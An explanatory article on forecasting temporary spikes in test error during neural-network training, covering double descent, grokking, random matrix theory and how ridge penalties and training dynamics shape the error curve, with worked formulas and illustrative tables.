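# Forecasting abrupt behavioural shifts during AI training with random matrix theory

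## What would it mean to forecast a bad stretch of training?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs match a collection of examples. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that grows with the size of the network's mistakes) and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the batches are random samples. An epoch is one pass through all the training data, which takes about 390 steps with 50,000 images and batches of 128. At intervals, developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which is a complete model from one moment of the run that someone can test, keep or release.

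Training loss measures how badly the network does on the examples it learns from. Test loss measures the same thing on data held out of training, and test error counts the wrong answers on that data. Training loss usually falls more or less steadily. If test loss starts to rise while training loss keeps falling, the network is overfitting, which means it is learning patterns in its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Label noise, meaning wrong answers in the training data, creates many such patterns. Experimenters often add it on purpose by giving a chosen fraction of the examples random wrong labels before training starts.

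The usual defence is early stopping, in which the developer ends the run once test error has failed to improve for a few epochs and keeps the best checkpoint so far. This only works if error stays high once it has risen. In some runs it falls again, occasionally below its previous best, and a developer who stopped early then misses the better checkpoint. A transient bad regime is a limited range of training time, model size or data size in which a model performs worse than on either side of it. The practical question is whether anyone can predict such a regime before the run reaches it.

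### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts a single good region. For squared error, the expected mistake on a new example splits into three terms, as Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, set out:

expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the error that comes from a model being too simple to capture the pattern in the data, and variance is the error that comes from fitting the quirks of a particular training sample. As models grow, bias falls and variance rises, so test error should follow a U-shaped curve, and the textbook advice is to choose a model size near the bottom.

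Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to larger models. They first used a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the N weights of the last layer need fitting. On 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, test error followed the U and then climbed to a peak at N = 10,000, one weight per example. This is the interpolation threshold, the point where a model can just fit all its training data. The model at the peak fitted its training digits but had no predictive ability on new ones. With more weights, test error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent.

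They then trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Each digit has ten outputs to fit, so the threshold should lie near 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units, and they found it there. SGD often finds poor fits for small networks, and the scatter can hide a peak, so below the threshold they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. Without this step, the curves were noisier but the double descent was still visible.

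Stephenson and Lee (2021) recount in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* that researchers had seen the peak in linear models by the late 1980s and that physicists analysed it in the early 1990s, before it was given its name. It was still unclear whether modern deep networks behaved the same way. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Deep Double Descent*, using ResNet18 (an 18-layer image classifier), smaller five-layer convolutional networks and transformers for translation. They varied the width of the layers and trained to completion, which for the ResNets meant 4,000 epochs. They trained the image models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes.

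| Data and network | Label noise | Peak across model sizes | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network with SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network with SGD | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
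| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

The peak is small enough to miss when the labels are clean, and label noise makes it much higher, according to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short summary of the same work.

The peak can also appear when the model stays the same size and the dataset grows. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so adding data moves the threshold, and the peak with it, towards larger models. A model that was beyond the peak can then be at it. Nakkiran and colleagues showed this with transformers translating German into English. At some intermediate sizes, a model trained on 18,000 sentences did worse than the same model trained on 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies the same effect in a linear model with a fixed number of features and a growing number of samples.

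The remaining axis is training time. A sufficiently large network trained on noisy labels first improves, then gets worse around the time its training error approaches zero, then improves again. This is epoch-wise double descent, the only one of the three forms that happens within a single training run, though plots of the three tend to hide this difference. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that each point on a model-size curve is a separate network trained from scratch. No network passes through the peak during training, and a developer who trains one model of one size sees only one point on the curve. The same is true of the data-size curve. It therefore makes sense to ask when a bad stretch will begin and end only for epoch-wise double descent. For the other two forms, a forecast is about which configuration to avoid.

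### How large and how long

Epoch-wise double descent occurs under a narrower range of conditions than the 2019 results might suggest. Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with between zero and 10% wrong labels, averaging over ten random seeds. Below 2.5% noise, they saw no epoch-wise double descent at any width. At 2.5%, they saw a small bump about the size of the ordinary jitter in test error. At the standard width with 2.5 to 5% noise, test error peaked and then fell to its lowest value of the run, so early stopping picks the wrong checkpoint in this range. At 10%, the peak was strong, but test error never fell back to its first minimum, so early stopping picks the right checkpoint.

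The experiments disagree on whether a run ends better than its first minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some runs with 10% noise did. A programmer who writes as stpn found the same in *Reproducing deep double descent*, after copying their recipe at seven widths. The larger networks got worse at around epochs 100 to 300 of 4,000, then recovered past their earlier best, though at 20% noise they never did. This is a learner's replication and deserves modest weight, but it gives the length of the bad stretch, which readers of the more formal papers mostly have to estimate from plots. Stephenson and Lee trained with SGD, while the other two trained their ResNets with Adam, a different optimiser, which may explain the disagreement. If so, a forecast cannot rely on the noise level alone.

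Nakkiran and colleagues proposed one quantity to cover all three axes. The effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure is the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

The procedure includes the network, the optimiser and the length of training, so EMC rises with both training time and network size. Their hypothesis is that when EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, anything that raises it lowers test error, and that raising it can do harm only when the two are nearly equal. They call the hypothesis informal because they set ε at 0.1 by rule of thumb and have no formula for the width of the range where raising EMC can do harm.

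Stephenson and Lee produced a counterexample to the hypothesis. They took a ResNet18 at successive epochs and used a formula to replace the weights of its final layer with approximations of the values they would reach after unlimited training. The networks still went from being unable to fit the data to being able to fit it, but the epoch-wise peak disappeared, and test error was as low as before or lower. The hypothesis also doesn't account for their finding that the peak requires a minimum level of noise. Reaching the interpolation threshold therefore seems insufficient by itself to cause a bad stretch during training, though it is still a good guide to when one will occur if there is enough noise.

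In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary runs often meet these conditions. They argue that the clean textbook forms of the effect typically come from training recipes that nobody would use in practice, and in their own example the effect disappeared without label noise. They also measured the network's internal representation separately from its last layer. The representation deteriorated while test accuracy fell, and during the recovery the noisy labels increasingly drove the updates to the last layer. Two checkpoints with the same test error, one before the error peaks and one after, can therefore be rather different models.

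Epoch-wise double descent may have triggers other than deliberate label noise. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports it in a classifier of simulated collider events when the classes were unbalanced, but not when they were balanced. The unbalanced dataset was also nearly nine times larger, so the imbalance may not be the cause.

### Grokking

A training run can also improve abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of simple algorithmic problems. A typical task of this kind is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. The networks soon fitted every training example, while their answers to unseen problems stayed at chance level. In some cases, test accuracy suddenly rose to perfect long afterwards, a delayed improvement called grokking. In hindsight, the long wait before the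 rise is also a bad stretch, but during it researchers don't know whether it will end.

How sudden the change is depends on what one measures. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) describes an abrupt shift from memorisation to generalisation. Chou and colleagues tracked how easily a network's internal representation separates the classes and found that this improved gradually throughout. On test data, between 5 and 50% of the total improvement came before test accuracy began to change. This would help forecasters if it held in general, because they could track the gradual change before the abrupt one appeared.

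### Spectra and phase transitions

Much of the theory that tries to predict these episodes uses the spectra of matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers that stretches vectors, more in some directions than in others. Its spectrum is the set of its eigenvalues (or singular values), which measure how much it stretches vectors in each independent direction. The covariance matrix of a dataset records how the features vary together, and a large eigenvalue of this matrix marks a direction in which the examples differ a lot.

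Random matrix theory describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. Although the individual entries are unpredictable, the distribution of the eigenvalues approaches a fixed shape as the matrix grows. For example, if the features are independent noise with variance 1, every eigenvalue of their true covariance matrix is 1. But when that matrix is estimated from twice as many examples as features, the eigenvalues spread out between about 0.09 and 2.9, in proportions given by the Marchenko-Pastur law. The directions at the bottom of that range seem to have almost no variance only because the sample is finite. The early physics papers on linear models used this law to locate the peak in test error.

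The habit of speaking of phase transitions comes from the same physicists. In a phase transition, a small change in a control quantity, such as temperature, changes the character of a whole system, as when water freezes. An order parameter is a measured quantity whose change marks the transition. For iron it is the magnetisation, which is zero above a certain temperature and positive below it. At the interpolation threshold, the control quantity can be the number of weights per example, and training error can serve as the order parameter, positive on one side and zero on the other. Transitions are perfectly sharp only in infinitely large systems. In a real network the change is spread over some range of sizes or steps, so even an exact theory predicts a range rather than a single point.

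### Three grades of prediction

An advance forecast is a prediction made before a run starts, from model size, data statistics or smaller runs, so the developer can still change the plan. An early warning is a signal seen during a run before the behaviour changes, and its lead time is the number of training steps between the warning and the change. Detection relies on a signal that appears with the change or after it. This is too late to act before the change, but it can still help the developer decide, for instance, which checkpoint to discard.

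Published work on abrupt transitions includes all three, often described in the same terms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) surveys earlier methods, including an equation by Aoyama and Wilcox that predicts when a language model will form induction heads (attention circuits that continue a repeated pattern) from the batch size, the context length and statistics of word pairs. This is an advance forecast, though it predicts the same time for two runs that differ only in their random seed. The survey also covers a method by Hoogland and colleagues that identifies stages of development in retrospect, which is detection.

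Effective model complexity is harder to classify as a forecast. It ties the peak in test error to the moment when the network can just fit its data, but its definition gives no way to find that moment without training. A developer who watches training error approach zero learns of the peak roughly as it arrives. To forecast the peak, the developer would have to calculate that moment beforehand from the data and the model.

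Seismologists have had longer to argue about this, and their requirements transfer well. An earthquake prediction, on the National Academies' definition, must give a range of magnitude, an area and a time interval, precisely enough that anyone can judge afterwards whether it succeeded. It should carry a confidence level, and its makers must record their failures along with their successes. (The words themselves do not transfer. Earthquake "early warning" systems, the American Geosciences Institute explains, detect a quake just after it has begun and alert places the shaking has not yet reached.)

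For a training run, the forecast has to name the behaviour, since test error, accuracy on one task and willingness to refuse a harmful request need not move together. It has to say when the change will come and how long the bad stretch will last, each with a margin of error, and how often the method raises an alarm over a run in which nothing happens. For a ResNet18 with 10% label noise, such a forecast might say that test error will pass its first minimum at epoch 100, give or take 30, and stay above it for about 200 epochs, from a method that cries wolf in one quiet run out of ten. (The margins and the false-alarm rate here are invented.)

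Leaving out false alarms exaggerates a method's success more than any other omission. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measured how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. In a sweep of 13 runs on a language task, this measure spiked before grokking in every run where the spike was detectable, sometimes with more than 90% of the time to grokking still remaining. But 12 of the 13 runs grokked, so the sweep had little chance of producing a false alarm. The time to grokking also varied with the learning rate, from about 1,700 to 115,000 steps, and a developer cannot tell from a spike alone how long the wait will be.

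*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) gives a fuller account, which makes the result look much weaker. On 17 fresh runs, 5 of which grokked, the alarm caught 4 of the 5 transitions but also went off in 6 of the 12 runs that never grokked. An alarm would therefore have raised a developer's estimate of the chance of grokking from 29% to 40%. For the correct alarms, the median lead time was 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426.

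A forecast must also beat a simple guess, such as the average time of the change in earlier runs with the same settings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* criticises Hennick and Corlouer for proposing a set of spectral warning signs without reporting this comparison, a lead time or a false-alarm rate. Strictness is justified because, in the paper's own experiments, a spectral indicator that needed no labelled data failed at the confirmation stage.

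## Why does error spike when a model can only just fit its data?

Linear regression has the same spike as larger models, and it is simple enough for an exact calculation. Suppose that n training examples have p features each, and that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². With the features in a matrix X of n rows and p columns, the labels in a column y and the noise in a column e,

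y = Xβ + e

where β holds the p true weights. The task is to recover β from X and y. There is one parameter per feature, so the interpolation threshold lies at p = n, where the number of unknowns equals the number of equations.

When p is smaller than n, least squares picks the weights with the lowest total squared error on the training examples:

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe

The second form comes from substituting for y. The estimate is right on average, and all of its error comes from the noise term, which is multiplied by the inverse of XᵀX. Inverting a matrix inverts its eigenvalues, so a very small eigenvalue becomes a very large multiplier.

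If the features are independent with variance 1, the excess test error (the expected squared mistake on a new example, beyond the σ² that nobody can avoid) is the squared distance between β̂ and β. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the standard result for its average over the noise, which in this case is

excess error = (σ²/n) × (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₚ)

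Here s₁ to sₚ are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n. A small eigenvalue means the training examples hardly differ in the corresponding direction. Regression still has to estimate a slope in that direction, and a little noise in the labels changes the estimate a lot, as it would for a line drawn through two points a millimetre apart.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The excess error now depends on the features only through their spectrum, which random matrix theory supplies. Let n and p grow while their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. For independent features with variance 1, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the density of the eigenvalues as

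density(s) = √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs)

between the edges s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and s₊ = (1 + √γ)², and zero outside them. When γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are also exactly zero, because n examples cannot vary in more than n directions.

The lower edge reaches zero at the interpolation threshold, γ = 1. The eigenvalues then range from 0 to 4, and so many lie near zero that the average of 1/s is infinite. On either side of the threshold, a gap separates zero from the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. At γ = 2, for example, half the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest lie between about 0.17 and 5.8.

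*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) explains the closing gap without using the law. In three dimensions, the first training example always reveals some variation in one direction. The second usually overlaps partly with the first, so it reveals less about a new direction. The third is unlikely to vary strongly in the one direction that the first two missed, so the training data probably show very little variation there. Further examples then add variation in that direction.

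### The size of the spike

Below the threshold, the average of 1/s under the law is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by σ² and the number of eigenvalues, then dividing by n, gives a noise term of σ²γ/(1 − γ).

Above the threshold, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges on the set with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. Its weights never move in the directions with zero eigenvalues, which Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call a frozen subspace. These directions add no noise. The damage comes from eigenvalues that are small but not zero, and as p grows past n there are fewer of them. The cost of the frozen directions is that the model learns nothing about the part of β that lies in them, and this adds a bias. If r² is the sum of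 the squared true weights, which measures the strength of the signal, Hastie's formulas for the limit are

excess error / σ² = γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

excess error / σ² = 1/(γ − 1) + (r²/σ²)(1 − 1/γ) for γ > 1

For 1,000 training examples and a signal as strong as the noise (r² = σ²), they give these values:

| Parameters p | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue (lower edge) | Noise term | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
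| 500 | 0.086 | 1 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.0026 | 9 | 0 |
| 990 | 0.000025 | 99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 1,100 | 0.0024 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |

Increasing the number of parameters from 900 to 990 makes the noise term eleven times larger. The formulas are limits for infinitely large problems, and they are least accurate close to the peak. With Gaussian features, the exact average for finite n is p/(n − p − 1), which gives 110 at p = 990, compared with 99 from the limiting formula. The difference is slight further from the peak, and Hastie and colleagues found that simulations with only 200 examples followed the limiting curve well.

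The same formulas can be used to predict in advance where the bad region starts and ends and how high the error rises, though only as model size changes, not over training time. A model should at least beat always guessing zero, which has an excess error of r². If the signal is five times as strong as the noise, least squares with 1,000 examples beats that guess only below about 833 parameters or above 1,250. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, no model past the threshold beats it, however large.

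### When the spike appears

Schaeffer and colleagues split the error on a single test example into contributions from each direction. A contribution is large only when the training features vary little in that direction, the test example has a large component in it, and the residuals line up with it. The residuals are the mistakes that even the best possible weights would make on the training data. In ordinary regressions on public datasets of life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes, the spike appeared at the threshold and disappeared when they removed any one of these conditions.

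The residuals can be a regular pattern that the model can't express, such as a curve when the model can only draw straight lines, so error can spike even when the labels are clean. This may be part of why some networks in *Deep Double Descent* had a peak across model sizes without added label noise. Linear regression produces no spike when the true relationship is linear and there is no noise.

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) singles out a 1989 experiment on artificial data by Vallet and colleagues among the early physics papers on the peak. A year later, Opper and colleagues proved that in particular settings the error falls as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1. The same history includes cases with no peak. In early experiments, linear support vector machines, which maximise the margin between two classes instead of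 minimising squared error, improved steadily. A forecast therefore has to account for the training objective as well as the numbers of examples and parameters.

### Random features

An important limitation of using linear regression to study neural networks is that it has exactly one parameter per input, so enlarging the model also changes the problem. In the calculation above, its error is also lowest below the threshold, whereas large networks often do best far beyond it.

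The random-feature model fixes both faults because the number of random features p, and so the number of weights to fit, can grow while the number of inputs d stays the same. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) derived the model's exact test error in the limit where n, p and d grow in proportion. The formula depends on p/d, n/d, the strength of the signal and the noise, the penalty on large weights, and the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input). Simulated errors, averaged over 20 random draws, agreed closely with the formula.

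The peak again lies at p = n, and this time it appears even when the labels contain no noise. In one case, the error spikes even though the true relationship is a straight-line function. A limited number of random nonlinear features cannot reproduce that function exactly, and the part they miss raises the error much as noise would. Beyond the peak, the error of the unpenalised model falls steadily as features are added, and the best models have far more parameters than examples.

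Mei and Montanari also found that random features partly regularise themselves. Each feature has a nonlinear part that is almost unrelated to those of the other features, and in a very wide model these parts act like a penalty on large weights. When the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the best explicit penalty for such a model is vanishingly small.

### Two peaks as data grow

In the linear calculation, error peaks where the number of examples equals the number of inputs, while in the random-feature calculation it peaks where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. A network's numbers of inputs and parameters can be very different, and D'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, showed that both peaks can occur in the same model. With 100 inputs, 1,000 random features and noise five times as strong as the signal,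 test error can peak at about 100 training examples and again at about 1,000.

Each random feature is the sum of a linear part, which is a weighted combination of the inputs, and a nonlinear remainder that behaves like independent noise. The linear parts vary in only 100 directions, so their smallest eigenvalues come closest to zero at 100 examples. The remainders vary in all 1,000 directions, and the gap above zero in the full spectrum closes only at 1,000 examples. At 100 examples, the remainders raise the small eigenvalues of the linear parts, so the first error peak is low and rounded.

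The first peak, which they call the linear peak, comes entirely from noisy labels. The second, the nonlinear peak, also comes from the random draw of the first layer. Near 1,000 examples, two models with different random features can make very different predictions after training on the same clean data. Mei and Montanari count this disagreement as bias because they average only over the label noise, while d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli count it as variance, but the total error is the same.

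The relative size of the two peaks depends on the activation function. On a scale of linearity from 0 to 1, the absolute value function scores 0, ReLU 0.5 and the S-shaped tanh function about 0.92. In the random-feature model, the linear peak stands out only when the noise is strong and the score is above about 0.8. D'Ascoli and colleagues found the same pattern in fully trained networks with three layers of weights and 196 inputs. Both peaks appeared with tanh, and the linear peak was much weaker with ReLU. The linear peak also formed earlier in training than the nonlinear one.

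Data can produce still more peaks when some features vary more than others. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) ran a regression with 30 features, 15 with a variance of 10 and 15 with a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the error peaked near 15 examples and again at 30. Photographs have structure at many scales, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found several linear peaks when they replaced random inputs with CIFAR-10 images. The nonlinear peak also moved to a little more than one example per parameter, because real images are easier to fit. Forecasting all the peaks therefore requires knowing the data's spectrum as well as its size.

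### How a ridge penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Deep learning uses a close relative called weight decay. The estimate becomes

β̂ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix before the inversion, so no eigenvalue can come close to zero. A direction with eigenvalue s now contributes s/(s + λ)² to the sum of noise terms, where it used to contribute 1/s. At p = 990 in the table, the smallest eigenvalue would contribute about 40,000 without a penalty and about 0.000025 with λ = 1.

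The penalty biases the model by shrinking every weight towards zero. For independent features of equal variance, the best penalty is λ = γσ²/r², which is heavier for noisier data. With this penalty, 1,000 examples and a signal as strong as the noise, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives a total excess error of 0.41σ² at 500 parameters, 0.59σ² at 900, 0.62σ² at 1,000, 0.64σ² at 1,100 and 0.78σ² at 2,000. The error no longer spikes, but it still rises slowly because in this example a signal of fixed total strength is spread over more weights, and each becomes harder to estimate.

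Nakkiran and colleagues proved that with the best penalty more data never hurts in this setting, at any finite n and p, provided the features are Gaussian. The argument is short. At the best penalty, the excess error is a sum with one term per direction,

σ² / (eigenvalue of XᵀX + pσ²/r²)

and each term gets smaller as its eigenvalue grows. Adding a training example can raise the eigenvalues of XᵀX but never lower them, so the expected error cannot go up. They proved a matching result for model size, in which a larger model uses a larger random selection of directions from a fixed set of features.

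The guarantee does not cover all data. In one counterexample, one feature is clean and the other is very noisy, so no single penalty suits both. Even with the best penalty, the expected error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two.

The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments on five-layer convolutional networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels for a million steps. With little or no weight decay, test error rose to a peak and then fell as width increased. With the best weight decay for each width, it fell almost steadily. But the best value changed with width, so a developer who carries one weight decay over from a smaller model could still run into the peak.

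The linear peak seems harder to remove. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that weight decay and averaging the predictions of several networks both reduced the nonlinear peak much more than the linear one. At the linear peak, the nonlinear parts of the features already act as a penalty, so adding a modest amount of weight decay changes little. But they tested only a few fixed penalties and did not tune one for each amount of data, so their result does not contradict the proof.

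These results limit how useful a forecast is. In the solvable models, a developer can compute the peak's location from the number of examples and parameters, and its height from the noise and the penalty, before training. But the developer could instead tune the penalty, which removes the peak. Tuning doesn't require knowing the noise level. Hastie and colleagues proved that, in large regressions, choosing the penalty by cross-validation (repeatedly testing on examples left out of the fit) does as well as the ideal choice. The forecast is most useful when trying several penalties would take too much compute, for example in a very large run whose settings come from smaller ones.

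Staying away from the threshold may also be bad advice. In one of Hastie's examples, the model lacks some of the relevant features and gains more of them as it grows. Well-tuned ridge regression did best there at around p = n, where regression without a penalty does worst.

### What counts as a parameter?

All of this assumes a meaningful way to count parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) objects to using the raw count as a measure of complexity. For example, a multi-layer network without activation functions can have far more weights than inputs, but its layers multiply out to a single linear function. As d'Ascoli and colleagues point out, such a network has only as many independent parameters as inputs. With 100 inputs and 10,000 weights, the threshold is at 100 examples, so a forecast from the raw count would be too high by a factor of 100.

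Penalties also lower the effective number of parameters. For ridge regression, statisticians often count a direction with eigenvalue s as s/(s + λ) of a parameter. In the example above with 1,000 examples, 1,000 parameters and the best penalty, the effective number is about 382. This is far below the threshold, which is another way to see why the model's error has no peak.

The objection is right about raw parameter counts, but it damages the theory less than it might seem. The derivation for linear regression depended on the parameter count only because that count determined the spectrum of independent features. For networks in general, effective model complexity can replace the parameter count. Lafon and Thomas note that this complexity also depends on regularisation, so lowering a fixed network's weight decay can make its error rise to a peak and then fall, just as adding parameters can.

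Measuring effective model complexity takes training runs, but for some very wide networks a developer can estimate the threshold without them. If training barely changes the weights, the network behaves like a linear regression whose features are the derivatives of its output with respect to each weight, taken at the random starting point. The developer can compute those features and their spectrum before training begins. But most networks change their features substantially as they learn, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly alter how a model behaves once it fits its data. For an ordinary network, the initial spectrum therefore gives only a rough estimate of the threshold, and a few small training runs are a safer way to find it.

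## When during a run does the error rise and fall?

The linear regression formulas given so far describe a model after unlimited training. To find when the error rises, we have to follow the weights as they change. Advani and Saxe did this for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Training time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so 380 units of time take 3,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

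### One direction at a time

Suppose that the weights start at zero and training minimises half the average squared error. Along each eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, the weight moves towards its final value independently of the others. In a direction with eigenvalue s, the remaining distance shrinks as exp(−st), so most of the learning takes a time of about 1/s. For features with variance 1, the expected squared mistake in that direction is

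β² exp(−2st) + (σ²/(ns)) (1 − exp(−st))²

where β is now the true weight in that direction alone. The first term is signal that the model has yet to learn, and it falls to zero. The second is label noise that the model has fitted. It rises from zero to σ²/(ns), the direction's share of the noise in a fully trained model.

Overfitting is worst in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, but the noise in those directions also takes the longest to fit. If the smallest eigenvalue is at the lower edge of the Marchenko-Pastur law, (1 − √γ)², where γ is the number of parameters per example, fitting the noise in its direction takes about 12 units of time at γ = 0.5, 380 at γ = 0.9 and 40,000 at γ = 0.99. The direction with the largest eigenvalue takes less than half a unit in all three cases. The worst overfitting near the interpolation threshold therefore happens very late. Advani and Saxe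 simulated networks with 300 inputs and half, one or two examples per parameter, and the error curves matched the theory closely. Noisier labels barely change the timing, because the time needed to reach a given low training error grows only with the logarithm of the noise variance.

Each direction has its own best moment to stop, when the sum of the two terms is smallest:

t = (1/s) ln(1 + nβ²s/σ²)

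With 1,000 examples, 900 parameters, and a signal as strong as the noise and spread evenly over the directions, the best time to stop ranges from t = 0.44 for the strongest direction to t = 1.11 for the weakest. After t = 1.11 every direction is getting worse, so test error can only rise until it levels off. Early stopping is the right response in this setting. In an example with a signal five times as strong as the noise, Advani and Saxe found that stopping at the best time gave an error within 3% of that from the best ridge penalty. They also point out that overtraining requires repeated data. If every training example is new, each step follows an unbiased estimate of the slope of the test error.

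### Why the error can fall again

A second descent requires directions that are learned slowly but still reduce the error once learned. In the calculation above, the weak directions are weak only by chance, because the sample is finite. New examples vary as much in these directions as in any other, so errors in the estimated weights carry over fully to the predictions. But a feature can also be weak in the data themselves, like the fine detail in a photograph. New examples then vary just as little in that direction, so fitting noise there adds no more error than fitting it elsewhere, and the direction may still carry a lot of signal.

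Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, analysed this case for linear regression with many more examples than features. They showed that the test error is very nearly a sum of separate bias-variance curves, one for each feature. If features come in groups that learn at the same speed, each group contributes

b exp(−2kt) + v (1 − exp(−kt))²

Here k is the learning speed (the variance of the features multiplied by their step size), b is the signal in the group, and v is the noise the group eventually fits, which is σ²/n per feature. A single curve of this kind falls and then rises. Two curves with minima at different times can add up to a double descent.

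As an illustration with invented numbers, take a fast group with k = 1, b = 1 and v = 0.5, and a slow group with k = 0.01, b = 1 and v = 0.1:

| Time t | Fast group | Slow group | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1.2 | 0.335 | 0.976 | 1.311 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.923 | 1.405 |
| 10.5 | 0.500 | 0.812 | 1.312 |
| 240 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.591 |
| unlimited | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 |

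The error falls from 2.0 to 1.31 near t = 1.2 as the model learns the fast features, then rises to 1.41 near t = 4 as it fits the noise in them. By then the model has barely learned the slow features. As it learns them, the error returns to 1.31 at about t = 10.5 and falls to 0.59 near t = 240. A developer who stopped at the first minimum would have more than twice the lowest error.

This model has far fewer parameters than examples, so it cannot fit all its training data and never reaches an interpolation threshold. Heckel and Yilmaz conclude that epoch-wise double descent has a different cause from the peak across model sizes, contrary to the effective model complexity hypothesis. They also found that the variance of a five-layer convolutional network rose throughout training, whereas across model sizes variance typically rises and then falls.

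The proposed remedy is to give the features different step sizes so that all the curves reach their minima together. In the example, slowing the fast group so that it reaches its minimum when the slow group does would lower the best error from 0.59 to 0.42.

### How much noise does it take?

Changing only v for the fast group in the same example gives three kinds of run. When v is below about 0.21, the slow group improves faster than the fast group deteriorates, so the error has no bump. Between 0.21 and about 1.5, the error rises temporarily but ends below its first minimum. Above 1.5, the error still has a bump but ends above its first minimum, so early stopping picks the right checkpoint. With v back at 0.5, the bump also disappears if the fast group is less than about twenty times as fast as the slow group.

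Stephenson and Lee found the same two critical noise levels in a model built on random matrix theory. The model's features follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, and label noise affects only the directions whose eigenvalue is at least 1, the average. The other directions are informative but slow to learn. The noise level and γ determine whether test error rises temporarily during training, and whether the best checkpoint comes at the end or earlier. All four combinations occur, but the temporary rise appears only near γ = 1.

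If the assumed noise were equal in every direction, the model would become the ordinary regression above, which has no second descent. Stephenson and Lee leave open which kind of noise best represents wrong labels in a real dataset.

Their ResNet18 experiments nevertheless showed the predicted order of regimes as label noise increased. Narrow networks had little or no bump at any noise level, also as predicted. The model also implies that the bump should disappear in very large networks. They didn't see this, perhaps because their networks were too small. They had to find a ResNet's two critical noise levels by training, since the linear model predicts only that such levels exist.

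### Solving the whole curve

These models assume the fast and slow groups. In the random-feature model, the groups arise from the features' linear parts, which are learned quickly, and their nonlinear remainders, which are learned more slowly. Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, derived this model's training and test error at every moment of gradient flow.

The formulas need seven numbers besides the time. Two describe the activation function, two give the numbers of features and examples per input, and the others are the label noise, the weight penalty and the size of the initial weights. Someone who knows all seven can forecast the entire test curve before training.

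In the solution, test error at the interpolation threshold dips before the spike forms. In one example, models stopped between t = 1 and t = 10 had lower test error than fully trained ones. With many more parameters than examples, test error can fall in two steps separated by a long plateau. The second step comes long after training error has settled, so a flat test curve is poor evidence that a run has finished improving.

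Bodin and Macris also found a true epoch-wise double descent when they used twice as many features as examples, noisy labels, a weak penalty and large initial weights. Large initial weights add to the error, and gradient flow removes them slowly in weak directions. The error takes far longer to fall again than to rise, and the bump is so wide that they plot it on a logarithmic time axis.

The derivation assumes, without a full proof, that certain random quantities settle to their averages in large models, and simulations support this assumption. The more serious limitation is that the first layer is never trained. Bodin and Macris say that extending the analysis to networks with several trained layers would be challenging.

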